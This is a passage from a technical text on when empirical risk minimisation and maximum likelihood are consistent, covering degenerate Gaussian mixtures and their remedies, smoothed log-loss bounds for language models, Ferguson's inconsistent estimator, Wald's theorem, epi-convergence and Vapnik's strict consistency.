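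R_n ≥ ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + h²/(4σ²)

The right-hand side tends to infinity as σ goes to zero or infinity, so the fitted σ eventually stays between two positive constants. The means may still tend to infinity, but the density of such a component tends to zero at every x, so we can make the parameter set compact by adding these limits.

Chen proves consistency for normal mixtures by this kind of argument. *On consistency of the MLE under finite mixtures of location-scale distributions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) extends it to logistic, extreme-value and t components. With k = 1, the result covers a single Gaussian of unknown variance. It requires equal variances, which would have been a strong assumption for Pearson's two species.

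In 1985 Richard Hathaway proposed requiring only that the ratio of any two standard deviations be at least a constant c between 0 and 1. If one component shrinks, all must shrink, and in a sample with more distinct values than components, some observation always lies far from every centre, so the likelihood is bounded. Maximum likelihood is consistent if the true ratios satisfy the constraint, and unlike a floor, the constraint doesn't depend on the units. But c is hard to choose. Rocci and colleagues point out that a value close to 1 may exclude the correct solution, while a value close to 0 allows spurious ones.

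Ratio constraints are also difficult to build into the usual fitting method, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM alternates between computing each observation's probability of belonging to each component and refitting the components with those probabilities as weights. In 2004, Salvatore Ingrassia replaced the ratio constraint by bounding the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix separately, between √c and 1/√c. These bounds are easy to impose and imply Hathaway's condition, but they again depend on the units of measurement. Rocci and colleagues restore the invariance by measuring the eigenvalues relative to a reference matrix that transforms with the data, and they use the data to choose how much to shrink the covariance matrices towards it.

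### Floors that shrink with the sample

If c can go to zero as n grows, the constraint eventually admits any true parameter. The bound can shrink very quickly. *Strong consistency of MLE for finite mixtures of location-scale distributions* studies lower bounds of e^(−n^d) on the standard deviations, with 0 < d < 1. A sequel with the same main title proves consistency for lower bounds of that size on their ratios, which settles a question of Hathaway's. The conditions on the component densities are mild. The first paper requires bounded densities with tails no heavier than |x|^(−β) for some β > 1, so even Cauchy components qualify.

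The floor can shrink at this rate because a spike at the floor on one observation lowers the average loss by only about n^d/n, which tends to zero. If the true components are all different, using one fitted component as a spike leaves too few to fit the rest of the data. This raises the average loss by some fixed amount γ, which exceeds the reduction when n is large. With a floor of e^(−n²), the spike could lower the average loss by about n, and consistency would fail.

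These floors give little protection at moderate sample sizes. For n = 1,000 and d = ½, the floor is about 2 × 10^(−14). In a two-component model with free weights, a spike at the floor lowers the total loss by about 24, allowing for its weight of 1/n and assuming that the other component has a standard deviation near 1. The learner avoids the spike only if fitting the data with one component instead of two raises the loss by more than 0.024 per observation. This may not hold when the two components overlap strongly.

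### Penalties

A penalty leaves every σ available but charges for small ones. Chen adds a term q_n(σ_j) to the total loss for each component and proves consistency under two main conditions. First, q_n has to be small relative to n at every fixed σ, and any reward it gives must be small relative to n uniformly in σ. Second, for large n and σ below (ln n)/n, the penalty must satisfy

q_n(σ) > (ln n)² |ln σ|

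Why (ln n)², when a spike on one observation gains only about |ln σ|? A spike can cover several observations that happen to lie close together. Chen shows that, almost surely for large n, every interval of length ε contains at most

2Mnε + 10 ln n

observations, where M is the maximum of the true density. So a very narrow component covers at most about 10 ln n of them, and each lowers the total loss by at most about |ln σ|. The penalty outweighs this once ln n exceeds 10, which happens at about 22,000 observations.

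One penalty that satisfies the conditions is

q_n(σ) = (1/n)(1/σ² + ln σ²)

with σ measured in units of the sample standard deviation, so that the choice of units doesn't matter. It reaches the required size at σ = (ln n)/n only when n is about 230,000. The proof therefore gives little assurance for ordinary samples, although a sufficient condition can of course fail while the estimator works well.

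Chen and Tan extend the method to several dimensions and test it on samples of 200 and 300. Their penalty, a_n times a similar expression, changes the EM update for the variance only slightly. In one dimension the new variance is

(S_j + 2a_n s_n²)/(n_j + 2a_n)

where n_j is the total probability that EM assigns to component j and S_j is its weighted sum of squared deviations. The penalty thus acts like 2a_n extra observations with the variance of the whole sample. For a component that sits on a single observation, S_j = 0 and n_j = 1. With n = 200 and a_n = 1/n, the update gives it a standard deviation of about 0.10 s_n, and with a_n = 1/√n about 0.35 s_n. The penalised estimate is strongly consistent if the learner knows an upper bound on the number of components. If the exact number is known, it also has the usual asymptotic efficiency of maximum likelihood.

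In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior on the covariance matrices, and Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari use an inverse Wishart prior for the same purpose. *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* (2026) applies Chen's form of penalty to mixtures of regressions, with the scale taken from the middle half of the responses. The paper omits the penalty when all components share one variance.

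### Mallik's sieves and ridge penalty

Mallik's consistency result for mixtures used a restricted parameter set, or sieve, with every mean and every ln σ_j between −T and T. Mallik also bounds the gradient of the loss on each sieve by a multiple of 1 + x². This gives a uniform law for the gradients when the data have a finite second moment, as Gaussian mixtures do. The multiples grow quickly with T, however. The bound on the derivative in ln σ_j is

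1 + 2e^(2T)(x² + T²)

and for T = 3, which permits standard deviations down to 0.05, the factor 2e^(2T) is already about 807. An EM program also has to project each update back onto the sieve.

To avoid choosing T, Mallik adds a ridge penalty to the average loss:

λ_n Σ over j of [m_j² + (ln σ_j)²]

For every λ_n > 0 the penalised criterion has a minimum, because a collapsing component gains at most |ln σ| per observation and the quadratic penalty eventually exceeds that. A spike on one observation gains only |ln σ|/n on average, so its net gain is at most

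|ln σ|/n − λ_n (ln σ)² ≤ 1/(4n²λ_n)

With n = 10,000 and λ_n = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.0000025, far too little to compensate for a lost component.

Mallik states that the estimate is consistent if λ_n → 0 and nλ_n → ∞, but only outlines the proof. The outline confines the minimisers to a growing sieve without showing how fast T may grow, even though the constants in the uniform law grow like e^(2T). It also assumes a lower bound on the weights, although the penalty does not act on them. The claim is plausible, since the spike calculation supports it, but consistency is less well established than the existence of a minimum.

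The penalty also biases the estimates. For a single Gaussian with known variance 1, the penalised estimate of the mean is X̄/(1 + 2λ_n). If the true mean is 1, n = 10,000 and λ_n = 1/√n = 0.01, the bias is about 0.02, twice the standard error. Mallik therefore suggests shrinking λ_n faster than 1/√n. With a fixed λ, the estimate converges to the minimiser of the penalised risk, and the penalty pulls its means towards 0 and its standard deviations towards 1, in whatever units the analyst chose.

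### Taking the weights from a density estimate

The repairs so far limit σ or charge for it. Lember and colleagues leave the means and variances free and change the way the learner picks the weights. Their pseudo-likelihood works in three steps:

1. Estimate the density of the data by a smooth curve f̂_n, usually a kernel estimate, which averages small bumps centred on the observations.
2. For each set of means and variances, choose the weights that minimise the integrated squared difference between f̂_n and the mixture density.
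3. Insert these weights into the likelihood and maximise it over the means and variances.

This rule prevents a narrow component from producing an unbounded spike. The integral of the squared density of N(m, σ²) is 1/(2σ√π), so giving a narrow component a fixed weight would make the squared difference very large. The best weight is at most of order σ, so the component's height at its centre, which is its weight divided by σ√(2π), stays bounded as σ shrinks.

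Lember and colleagues prove that the means, variances and weights all converge almost surely to the true ones, up to relabelling. They assume that the number of components is known, that the true components are distinct and have positive weights, and that f̂_n stays bounded and converges to the true density in integrated squared distance. If f̂_n is a kernel estimate, its bumps must narrow as n grows, but not too quickly. The learner has to choose a bandwidth instead of a floor or a penalty, and also has to solve a small optimisation problem for the weights at every candidate parameter. The theorem covers only one-dimensional data.

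Earlier proofs do not apply directly, because the weights depend on the whole sample and the criterion is no longer an average of one fixed loss. In earlier simulations cited by Lember and colleagues, the method usually beat estimators based on squared distance alone, and sometimes also beat the local solution from EM. It did particularly well with many components, where removing the weights from the search helps most.

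### The consistent local solution

Another approach is to keep the likelihood unchanged and look for a good local minimum of the empirical risk. If the true components are distinct, the true parameter has a compact neighbourhood that excludes its relabelled copies and on which all standard deviations are bounded away from zero. The risk has a unique minimiser there, so by the uniform law and the argmin theorem, R_n has a local minimum close to that minimiser for all large n. Nicholas Kiefer proved in 1978, for a closely related model, that such a solution is consistent and asymptotically efficient.

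The good solution is hard to recognise. Besides the collapsed solutions, the empirical risk can have spurious local minima, where a component with small variance and small weight fits a few observations that lie close together by chance. These minima may have a lower empirical risk than the good solution. EM also moves extremely fast towards a collapsed solution if it starts near one, a result that Rocci and colleagues credit to Christophe Biernacki and Stéphane Chrétien.

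Analysts therefore run EM from many starting points, discard the degenerate results and keep the best of the rest. Chen considers this practice respectable and also suggests starting from a consistent estimate, such as one based on moments. In 2012, Byungtae Seo and Daeyoung Kim proposed checking the candidates by deleting the few observations with the highest likelihood and comparing the candidates on the rest, since a spurious solution gets its advantage from those few points. Chen and Tan find that discarding degenerate results works well in one dimension but that penalties work better in several. They concede that discarding lacks solid theoretical support.

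### Clipping and smoothing a log loss

A classifier's log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Since p is at most 1, this loss is never negative, whereas the negative log of a density can fall without bound. The loss is still unbounded above, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Clipping keeps each predicted probability of a yes-or-no event between η and 1 − η, so the loss is at most |ln η|, about 4.6 for η = 0.01. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines noisy verdicts from language models used as judges, proves that the best clipped prediction is the permitted probability nearest the true one. With η = 0.01, the best prediction for an event of true probability 0.001 is therefore 0.01, and the excess risk is about 0.007. If the true probability is already in the permitted range, clipping adds no risk at the optimum.

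The clipping limit can also grow with the sample size n. *Regularized ERM on random subspaces* (2022) clips the score in logistic regression at ±ln n. A confident correct prediction then has a loss of at most ln(1 + 1/n), so clipping raises the loss by no more than 1/n, and no loss exceeds ln(1 + n).

With K possible outcomes, it is often more convenient to mix the predictions with a uniform distribution:

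p_α = (1 − α)p + α/K

These smoothed probabilities still sum to one, which they would not if the learner only raised the small ones to a floor. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives generalisation bounds for both methods. Under smoothing, the loss is at most ln(K/α). When the prediction changes, the loss changes by at most K/α times the total variation distance between the two predictions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event). *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses these two facts to apply results for bounded Lipschitz losses to log loss. Smoothing raises the loss by at most ln(1/(1 − α)), because p_α is at least (1 − α)p. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) bounds this increase by 2α for α up to one half.

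Smoothing does not repair the Gaussian mixture, however. Chen's counterexample is itself a single Gaussian smoothed with weight one half towards N(0, 1). The large loss at points far from m keeps a single Gaussian from collapsing, and smoothing limits that loss.

Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a finite vocabulary, so smoothing does work for them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use it to bound the loss of models in the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They round each parameter to a few bits, so that the possible models are countable, and their bound holds for all of these at once. Its main ingredient is a complexity C, roughly the number of bits in the rounded model times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of size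 V, the best α is about C/(1 + C). The vocabulary and the smoothing together then add

C ln V + √(2C)

to the bound.

In a typical case, Finzi and colleagues take V = 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes C about 1/9. The first term is then about 1.2 and the second about 0.5. With the effects of rounding and of variation in the loss included, the bound on the smoothed model is about 1.8 above the original model's training loss of roughly 2. The bound is therefore about 3.8, far below the loss of 10.8 from uniform guessing, so it is informative, though loose.

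The bound applies to the average expected loss of each token given the actual text before it, not to the loss on new documents. It also applies only to the rounded and smoothed model, not to the unsmoothed one, whose loss on a single token can be arbitrarily large. With C = 1/9, α is 0.1, so about one in ten tokens sampled from the smoothed model would be uniformly random.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, smooth the predictions of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B in the same way. They keep each model fixed and attach a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal activations in terms of a few active features. Their uniform bound covers sets of features rather than the model's parameters, and it beats random guessing once there are about 50,000 evaluation samples. Because the model is fixed before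 the evaluation, the ordinary law of large numbers at a single parameter would be enough to estimate its smoothed loss. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound, but justify theirs by the link it makes between generalisation and the model's internal features.

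## Can ERM fail on a compact set with a continuous loss?

ERM can fail even on a compact set with a continuous loss. The parameter set for the Gaussian mixtures was not compact, because the standard deviation could approach zero without reaching it, but "An Inconsistent Maximum Likelihood Estimate", published by Thomas Ferguson in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1982, gives a counterexample on the compact interval [0, 1]. The loss is continuous in θ, different parameters give different distributions, and a maximum likelihood estimate exists for almost every sample. Yet the estimate almost surely tends to 1, whatever the true parameter is.

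### Ferguson's density

Each distribution in the model mixes the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], with weight θ, and a triangular peak centred on θ, with weight 1 − θ:

f_θ(x) = θ/2 + [(1 − θ)/δ(θ)] max(0, 1 − |x − θ|/δ(θ))

δ(θ) = (1 − θ) exp(1 − (1 − θ)^(−4))

δ(θ) is half the width of the peak at its base. At θ = 0, δ(θ) equals 1 and the density is the triangle 1 − |x|. At θ = 0.5, δ(θ) is about 1.5 × 10^(−7). At θ = 1 there is no peak, and the density is 1/2 everywhere.

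The loss −ln f_θ(x) is continuous for θ < 1, because δ is continuous and positive there. Near θ = 1, the peak lies between 2θ − 1 and 1. For any x < 1, the peak therefore lies to the right of x once θ exceeds (1 + x)/2, and the density at x is then θ/2, which tends to 1/2 as θ → 1. At θ = 0 the loss is infinite at x = −1 and x = 1, but these points have probability zero. The model is identifiable, since the density at the left end of the interval is θ/2.

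The proof compares two bounds on the empirical risk.

Step 1: parameters away from 1. Take any α < 1. For θ ≤ α, the density is at most exp((1 − α)^(−4)), so for every sample

R_n(θ) ≥ −(1 − α)^(−4) for all θ in [0, α]

Step 2: a peak on the largest observation. Let M_n be the largest of the n observations, which is positive for large n, and set θ = M_n. The loss at that observation is at most 1 − (1 − M_n)^(−4), and the loss at each of the others is at most ln(2/M_n), thanks to the uniform part of the density. So

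R_n(M_n) ≤ ln(2/M_n) + [1 − (1 − M_n)^(−4)]/n

Step 3 bounds how fast M_n approaches 1. If the true parameter is 0, an observation exceeds 1 − s with probability s²/2. For any c > 0, the probability that M_n is more than c n^(−1/4) below 1 is therefore at most exp(−c²√n/2). The sum of these probabilities over n is finite, so n(1 − M_n)^4 tends to zero almost surely by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. The same conclusion holds for any other true θ, because large observations are then more common: the uniform part alone contributes θs/2 to the probability of exceeding 1 − s.

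The bound in step 2 therefore tends to minus infinity, while the bound in step 1 stays fixed, so for all large n, every minimiser of R_n lies above α. Since α can be as close to 1 as we like, the estimate tends to 1.

This happens in quite small samples. Suppose n = 100 and the true θ is 0. We expect one observation above 0.86, so take 0.86 as the largest. At θ = 0.86, the log density is about 2,499 for this observation and about −0.85 for each of the others. The average log density is therefore about 24, compared with about −0.5 at the true parameter. On fresh data, however, the risk is 0.85 at θ = 0.86 and 0.5 at θ = 0. With more data the estimate gets closer to 1, where the risk is ln 2, so the excess risk tends to ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19.

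The peak that produces this result has a half-width of about 10^(−1086), which rounds to zero in double precision. Plotting the likelihood on a grid would almost certainly miss the peak.

Ferguson's likelihood behaves like the moving spike of the first section, but with the dip near the right end. The largest observation is typically about √(2/n) below 1, so its loss falls by about n²/4, far more than the order n needed for a single observation to affect the average. The average loss therefore falls by about n/4.

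### The missing bound

The loss has no integrable envelope. For x between 0 and 1, setting θ = x gives a log density of at least (1 − x)^(−4) − 1. If the true density is 1 − |x|, this lower bound has infinite expectation, because the expectation includes the integral of s^(−3) near s = 0, where s = 1 − x.

If we restrict Θ to [0, 1 − ε], the density is at most exp(ε^(−4)), so the log density has a constant upper bound and maximum likelihood is consistent for every true parameter in the restricted set. The required sample can still be large. For ε = 0.1, the bound on the log density is 10,000. With 10,000 observations from θ = 0, a peak on an observation just below 0.9 adds about 0.96 to an average log density of −0.80, which raises it well above the average at θ = 0. With 100,000 observations, the peak adds at most 0.1, which is too little to raise the average above that at θ = 0.

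However, an infinitely tall peak does not by itself make maximum likelihood inconsistent. If we replace the exponent −4 in δ(θ) with −1/2, the density is still unbounded over Θ, but the highest log density at x grows only like (1 − x)^(−1/2), which has a finite expectation under every parameter. Maximum likelihood is then consistent.

A domination condition bounds the loss from both sides, but only the failure of the lower bound mattered. (An upper bound on the log density is a lower bound on the loss.) ERM goes wrong when the empirical risk of a bad parameter is far too low, because the learner may then choose that parameter, whereas an empirical risk that is far too high only leads the learner to avoid it.

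In the lecture slides *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Nobel (2023) assumes an integrable bound on the absolute value of the log density ratio and notes that one cannot drop it. But one can drop the lower bound, as Wellner does in a version of Abraham Wald's theorem adapted from Ferguson's 1996 textbook, which assumes only the upper bound.

### Wald's theorem

The one-sided theorem also weakens continuity. A loss is lower semicontinuous in θ if, whenever parameters θ_k converge to θ,

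l(θ, x) ≤ lim inf l(θ_k, x)

So the loss may drop suddenly at θ itself, but it may not be lower all the way up to θ and then jump up. It may also take the value +∞. Suppose that

- Θ is compact;
- l(θ, x) is lower semicontinuous in θ for every x;
- l(θ, x) ≥ −F(x) for every θ, where F ≥ 0 and E F(X) < ∞;
- the infimum of l(θ, x) over any small ball of parameters is measurable in x;
- R(θ) is finite for at least one θ.

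Then the risk has a set of minimisers Θ*, and if the slack η_n tends to zero, the distance from θ̂_n to Θ* tends to zero almost surely.

To prove this, let m_r(θ, x) be the infimum of the loss over the ball of radius r around θ. As r shrinks, this infimum increases to l(θ, x), by lower semicontinuity. Since −F bounds it from below, the monotone convergence theorem gives

E m_r(θ, X) → R(θ) as r → 0

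even if R(θ) is infinite. The lower bound also makes R lower semicontinuous, by Fatou's lemma, so R attains a minimum on every non-empty compact set.

Fix ε > 0 and let K be the set of parameters at distance ε or more from Θ*. If K is empty, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise K is compact and the lowest risk on it exceeds R*, so we can choose a number c strictly between them. Each θ in K has a ball on which the expected infimum is above c, and finitely many of these balls cover K. By the strong law, which also holds for an expectation of +∞, the sample average of the infimum exceeds c on each of these balls for all large n. R_n is at least that average on each ball, so it exceeds c on all of K. But R_n(θ*) tends to R* < c for any fixed minimiser θ*, so the learner's choice lies outside K for all large n.

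Wald's own theorem is the case where the loss is the negative log of f_θ(x)/f_θ0(x). As before, the true parameter is the only minimiser if the model is identifiable.

Wald's theorem does not require an upper bound on the loss. Suppose the data are uniform on [0, 2] and we fit a uniform distribution on [0, θ], with θ between 1 and 3. The loss is ln θ if x ≤ θ and infinite otherwise, so it has no finite envelope. But it is lower semicontinuous and never negative, so the theorem applies. The estimate, which is the larger of 1 and the largest observation, does tend to 2.

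However, the risk of this estimate is infinite for every n. The largest observation is almost surely below 2, so the fitted distribution gives probability zero to values that will occur. With 100 observations, about 1% of new ones fall outside the fitted interval. Wald's theorem guarantees that the parameter converges, but a further condition, such as continuity of the risk, is needed for its risk to converge to R*.

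The sinusoid sin(2πx/θ) is another example. It cannot be made continuous at θ = 0, but setting it to −1 there makes it lower semicontinuous, much as Nobel makes sin(1/x) upper semicontinuous by setting it to 1 at x = 0. The risk at θ = 0 is then −1, and approximate minimisers converge to θ = 0, but a learner who chooses a small positive θ still has a risk close to 0.

A log loss computed from probabilities is never negative, so it always satisfies the lower bound. Ferguson's example therefore no longer shows a failure once the data are rounded. Suppose an analyst records each observation to two decimals and uses the probability of each recorded value as its likelihood. At θ = 0.86, the recorded value 0.86 has a probability of about 0.15, compared with 0.0043 for most other values. With n = 100, this peak lowers the average loss by only about 0.035, to 5.42, which is still above the true parameter's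 average loss of about 5.11.

### Grouping observations

A single Gaussian with free mean and variance violates the lower bound because it can collapse onto any one observation. Maximum likelihood is still consistent for this model, since a Gaussian cannot collapse onto two different observations at once.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, grouped observations to get around this obstacle. They studied models that have a new unknown quantity for each observation, such as a straight-line model in which both variables contain errors. Michael Perlman made grouping part of a general theory in a 1972 paper on approximate maximum likelihood estimators, published in the proceedings of the Sixth Berkeley Symposium.

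For a set Λ of parameters, let

I_k = inf over θ in Λ of (1/k) [l(θ, X_1) + ... + l(θ, X_k)]

I_k is the infimum over Λ of the average loss on k observations. The empirical risk R_n(θ) equals the average, over all groups of k observations in the sample, of the mean loss in the group. For θ in Λ, each group's mean loss is at least that group's infimum, so the infimum of R_n over Λ is at least the average of the group infima. If E I_k > −∞, that average converges almost surely to E I_k, by a strong law for averages over groups. One can therefore replace single observations with groups of k throughout the proof of Wald's theorem.

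The same identity, with n = k + 1, shows that E I_k never decreases as k grows. A larger group can only help.

For the Gaussian, k = 2 is enough. On two observations x_1 and x_2, the best fit has its mean halfway between them and a standard deviation of |x_1 − x_2|/2, so the average loss of the pair is at least

½ ln(2πe) + ln(|x_1 − x_2|/2)

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the observations get closer together, but slowly enough that its expectation is finite if the data have a bounded density and a finite second moment. For standard normal data, the expected lowest loss is −∞ for one observation, 0.44 for two, 0.93 for three and 1.31 for ten. It approaches the true minimum risk of 1.42 from below as the sample grows.

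The set of all means m and positive standard deviations σ is not compact, but using pairs of observations solves that problem too. If x_1 and x_2 differ, the average loss of the pair tends to infinity as σ tends to zero or infinity, or as m tends to plus or minus infinity. We can therefore add one parameter "at infinity" with infinite loss. The enlarged set is compact and the pair loss is lower semicontinuous on it, so Wald's argument gives consistency.

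Grouping does not help with Ferguson's example or with an unrestricted Gaussian mixture. In Ferguson's example, a peak on the largest observation in a group of k, M_k, lowers the group's total loss by about (1 − M_k)^(−4), which has infinite expectation for every k. In the mixture, one component can still collapse onto a single observation in the group.

Peter Huber's normalisation, from a 1967 paper on maximum likelihood, deals with a different difficulty, a lower bound that fails because Θ is unbounded. It subtracts a baseline a(x) from the loss and divides by a positive function b(θ), and then requires only that

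[l(θ, x) − a(x)]/b(θ) ≥ −h(x) with E h(X) < ∞

together with conditions on how b and the ratio behave at the edge of Θ.

The Gaussian loss with σ = 1 shows what the division achieves. Take the heavy-tailed data from the Gaussian section, with mean 3 and an infinite second moment, and again use the loss at m = 0 as the baseline, which leaves m²/2 − mx. The infimum of this difference over all real m is −x²/2, which has an infinite expectation, and averaging over a group does not help. But dividing by b(m) = 1 + m² gives

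(m²/2 − mx)/(1 + m²) ≥ −|x|/2

and E|X| is finite. For |m| ≥ 7, the ratio is at least 0.49 − 0.14|x|. The average of this bound tends to 0.07, so for all large n every such m has a higher empirical risk than m = 0. The minimiser therefore stays in [−7, 7], where a uniform law for the difference holds.

None of these integrability conditions is necessary for consistency. *Epi-Convergence of Sequences of Normal Integrands and Strong Consistency* (Hess, 1996) gives the example of estimating an arbitrary distribution on the positive integers. The maximum likelihood estimate is the observed frequency of each integer, and these frequencies converge to the true probabilities. But if the true probability of x is proportional to 1/(x (ln x)²) for x ≥ 2, the expectation of −ln f_θ0(X) is infinite, so the log density ratio has no integrable upper bound. Grouping does not help, because the expectation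 of a group's average is also infinite.

### Epi-convergence

Uniform convergence controls errors in both directions, while pointwise convergence does not even control the minimisers. Epi-convergence lies between what these two notions achieve and suits minimisation. The functions R_n epi-converge to R if, for every θ in Θ,

- every sequence θ_n → θ satisfies lim inf R_n(θ_n) ≥ R(θ), and
- some sequence θ_n → θ satisfies lim sup R_n(θ_n) ≤ R(θ).

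The name comes from the epigraph, the set of points on or above a function's graph. Epi-convergence means that the epigraphs converge as sets.

The moving spike g_n converges pointwise to 1 − θ, which equals 1 at θ = 0. But g_n(1/n) tends to −1, so 1 − θ is not the epi-limit, which equals −1 at θ = 0 and 1 − θ everywhere else. The minimisers of g_n converge to 0, the minimiser of the epi-limit.

If the spike points upward instead, adding a bump of height 2 at 1/n, the uniform gap is again 2 for every n. But the bump does not lower any value, and at θ = 0 the function equals 1 for every n, so the sequence does epi-converge to 1 − θ. Each function in the sequence has its minimiser at θ = 1, as the limit does.

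If R_n epi-converges to R and θ̂_n is an approximate minimiser of R_n with slack tending to zero, then any limit of a subsequence of θ̂_n minimises R. Hess also proves that R_n almost surely epi-converges to R when the loss is non-negative and lower semicontinuous and its risk is not infinite everywhere. The observations need only be pairwise independent, and Θ need not be compact. The result still holds for a loss that can be negative if each θ has a neighbourhood on which the loss has an integrable lower bound. In Ferguson's example, this condition fails only at θ = 1.

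Lachout, Liebscher and Vogel (2005), in *Strong Convergence of Estimators as εn-Minimisers of Optimisation Problems*, note that uniform convergence implies epi-convergence whenever the limit is lower semicontinuous. For convex functions on a Euclidean space, epi-convergence to a finite convex function is equivalent to uniform convergence on every compact set. To show that minimisers are consistent, Lachout and colleagues assume even less than epi-convergence. They require its lower bound only at parameters outside Θ* and its upper bound only at one parameter in Θ*.

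Their conditions cover losses with jumps and parameters that the data cannot determine. In one example, a regression follows one line up to a threshold and another line above it, and no inputs fall in an interval around the true threshold. Every threshold in that interval predicts equally well, so least squares cannot identify the true one. The slopes and intercepts still converge to their true values.

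In another example, the data are lifetimes that may be censored, meaning that observation stops before the lifetime ends. The analyst replaces the sample average with one based on the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the lifetime distribution, which accounts for censoring. This is not an average of independent losses, but a law of large numbers for Kaplan–Meier averages gives the lower and upper bounds.

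The one-sided condition is particularly convenient when the learner chooses a density from a large class. A uniform law for −ln f(x) would also require controlling the loss where f is close to zero, so people who rely on a uniform law often replace the log-likelihood of f with that of an average of f and a reference density. *Variational Analysis of Constrained M-Estimators* avoids this by using epi-convergence. Its main condition for maximum likelihood is that each density f in the class has a neighbourhood in which the highest log density at X has a finite expectation. This holds if the densities share a constant upper bound, or one that grows exponentially in ‖x‖ provided that ‖X‖ has a finite expectation.

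### When minimisers escape

Epi-convergence does not guarantee that minimisers converge. On the real line, let R(θ) = θ²/(1 + θ²), and let the nth function be R minus a triangular dip of depth 2 centred at n. The dip eventually leaves every bounded interval, so these functions epi-converge to R, whose minimiser is 0. But the nth function's minimiser is close to n, so the minimisers go to infinity.

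A compact Θ rules this out. For other parameter sets, Lachout and colleagues assume that there is some number a and some compact set such that, once n is large, at least one parameter has empirical risk below a and all such parameters lie in the compact set.

Cavazos-Cadena and González-Farías (2007), in *A Basic Result on the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, show that maximum likelihood estimates are consistent if and only if, for each true parameter, some compact set almost surely contains all of them from some n onwards. They assume an identifiable model, a one-sided integrability condition near each parameter, a condition on where the densities are positive, and that the estimates exist for large n. Under the same assumptions, if Θ is a whole Euclidean space and the estimates do not depend on the order of the observations, they converge to the true parameter whenever they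 stay bounded.

In their example of failure, the parameters are 0, 1, 2, and so on, and any two are at distance 1. Parameter 0 gives a density φ that is positive on the whole real line. Parameter k ≥ 1 gives φ restricted to [−k, k] and rescaled to integrate to one. The estimate is the smallest k ≥ 1 whose interval contains all the data, because the rescaled density is higher on a shorter interval. If the true parameter is 0, the estimate therefore goes to infinity as n grows. When φ is the standard normal density and n = 100, the estimate is 3 about three times out of four.

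Whether this counts as a failure depends on the metric on Θ. The density for k = 3 is only 0.3% higher than φ on its interval, and the densities approach φ as k grows. If we measure the distance between 0 and k as 1/k, and between j and k as |1/j − 1/k|, Θ becomes compact. The log density ratios are bounded above by a constant, so Wald's theorem applies and the same estimates converge to 0.

Ferguson's Θ is compact without any such change of metric, but the integrability condition fails at θ = 1. If we remove that parameter, the condition holds at every remaining θ. For large n the estimates are the same as before, and they now leave every compact subset of [0, 1).

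## Does ERM need uniform convergence to succeed?

Wald's theorem assumes a limit on how low the loss can go near each parameter. ERM can also succeed with no restriction on most of the parameters, though for an uninteresting reason. If we add one parameter whose loss is −1 on every observation to the lookup tables from the first section, ERM always chooses that parameter, which is also the best choice. Some table is still right on the whole sample and wrong everywhere else, so the uniform gap is still at least 1 for every n.

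Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, calls this trivial consistency. It complicates the search for a necessary and sufficient condition, because a single dominating parameter makes the rest of the family irrelevant to whether ERM is consistent.

### Strict consistency

Vapnik and Chervonenkis excluded such cases by asking for more. For any number c, let Θ_c be the set of parameters whose risk is at least c. ERM is strictly consistent if, for every c with a non-empty Θ_c,

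inf over Θ_c of R_n(θ) → inf over Θ_c of R(θ)

in probability. The lowest empirical risk must therefore remain a good estimate after someone has removed all the best parameters. In the example, c = 1/2 removes the added parameter and the better tables. Every remaining table has a risk of at least 1/2, but some have an empirical risk of 0.

Their theorem assumes that all the risks lie between two constants. ERM is then strictly consistent if and only if

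sup over θ in Θ of [R(θ) − R_n(θ)] → 0

in probability, which is a one-sided uniform law.

If the one-sided law holds, R_n cannot fall far below R anywhere on Θ_c, so its infimum there cannot be much too low. The ordinary law of large numbers, applied at one nearly best parameter of Θ_c, keeps the infimum from being much too high. For the converse, fix ε > 0. Because the risks are bounded, finitely many levels c_j, spaced ε apart, cover their range. By strict consistency, with probability tending to one, every θ with R(θ) ≥ c_j satisfies R_n(θ) ≥ c_j − ε, for all levels at once. The risk of any θ is less than ε above some level, so R_n(θ) > R(θ) − 2ε.

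Vapnik (1999) concluded in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that any analysis of ERM must be a worst-case analysis, because the supremum covers all of Θ. That follows for strict consistency, but a learner who only wants low risk doesn't need strict consistency.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the theorem for ordinary consistency and the two-sided gap Δ_n. That version is false when the distribution is fixed. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and let the learner choose among all classifiers that are wrong at only finitely many points. Each has risk zero, so ERM is consistent. But some classifier in the class is wrong at all n observations, so Δ_n = 1. The two-sided version is correct for classification if a single rate must hold for all distributions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) recall in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that, in this setting, a problem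 is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds.

For maximum likelihood, there is no need to remove the good parameters. Vapnik states that if all the densities lie between two positive constants, then the one-sided law is equivalent to convergence of the lowest empirical risk to the lowest risk under every true density in the family. Gaussian densities have no positive lower bound, so this theorem does not cover them.

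### A convex problem that ERM cannot solve

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues looked beyond classification, at stochastic convex optimisation. Here Θ is a closed, bounded, convex set, and the loss is convex and Lipschitz in θ. In their example, the learner looks for the centre of a distribution from observations with missing coordinates. Put the true centre at 0, and let Θ be the unit ball in the space of infinite sequences with a finite sum of squares. Each observation reveals each coordinate with probability 1/2, independently. Write α_i = 1 if it reveals coordinate i and α_i = 0 otherwise. The loss is the length of the revealed part of θ:

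l(θ, α) = √(Σ α_i θ_i²)

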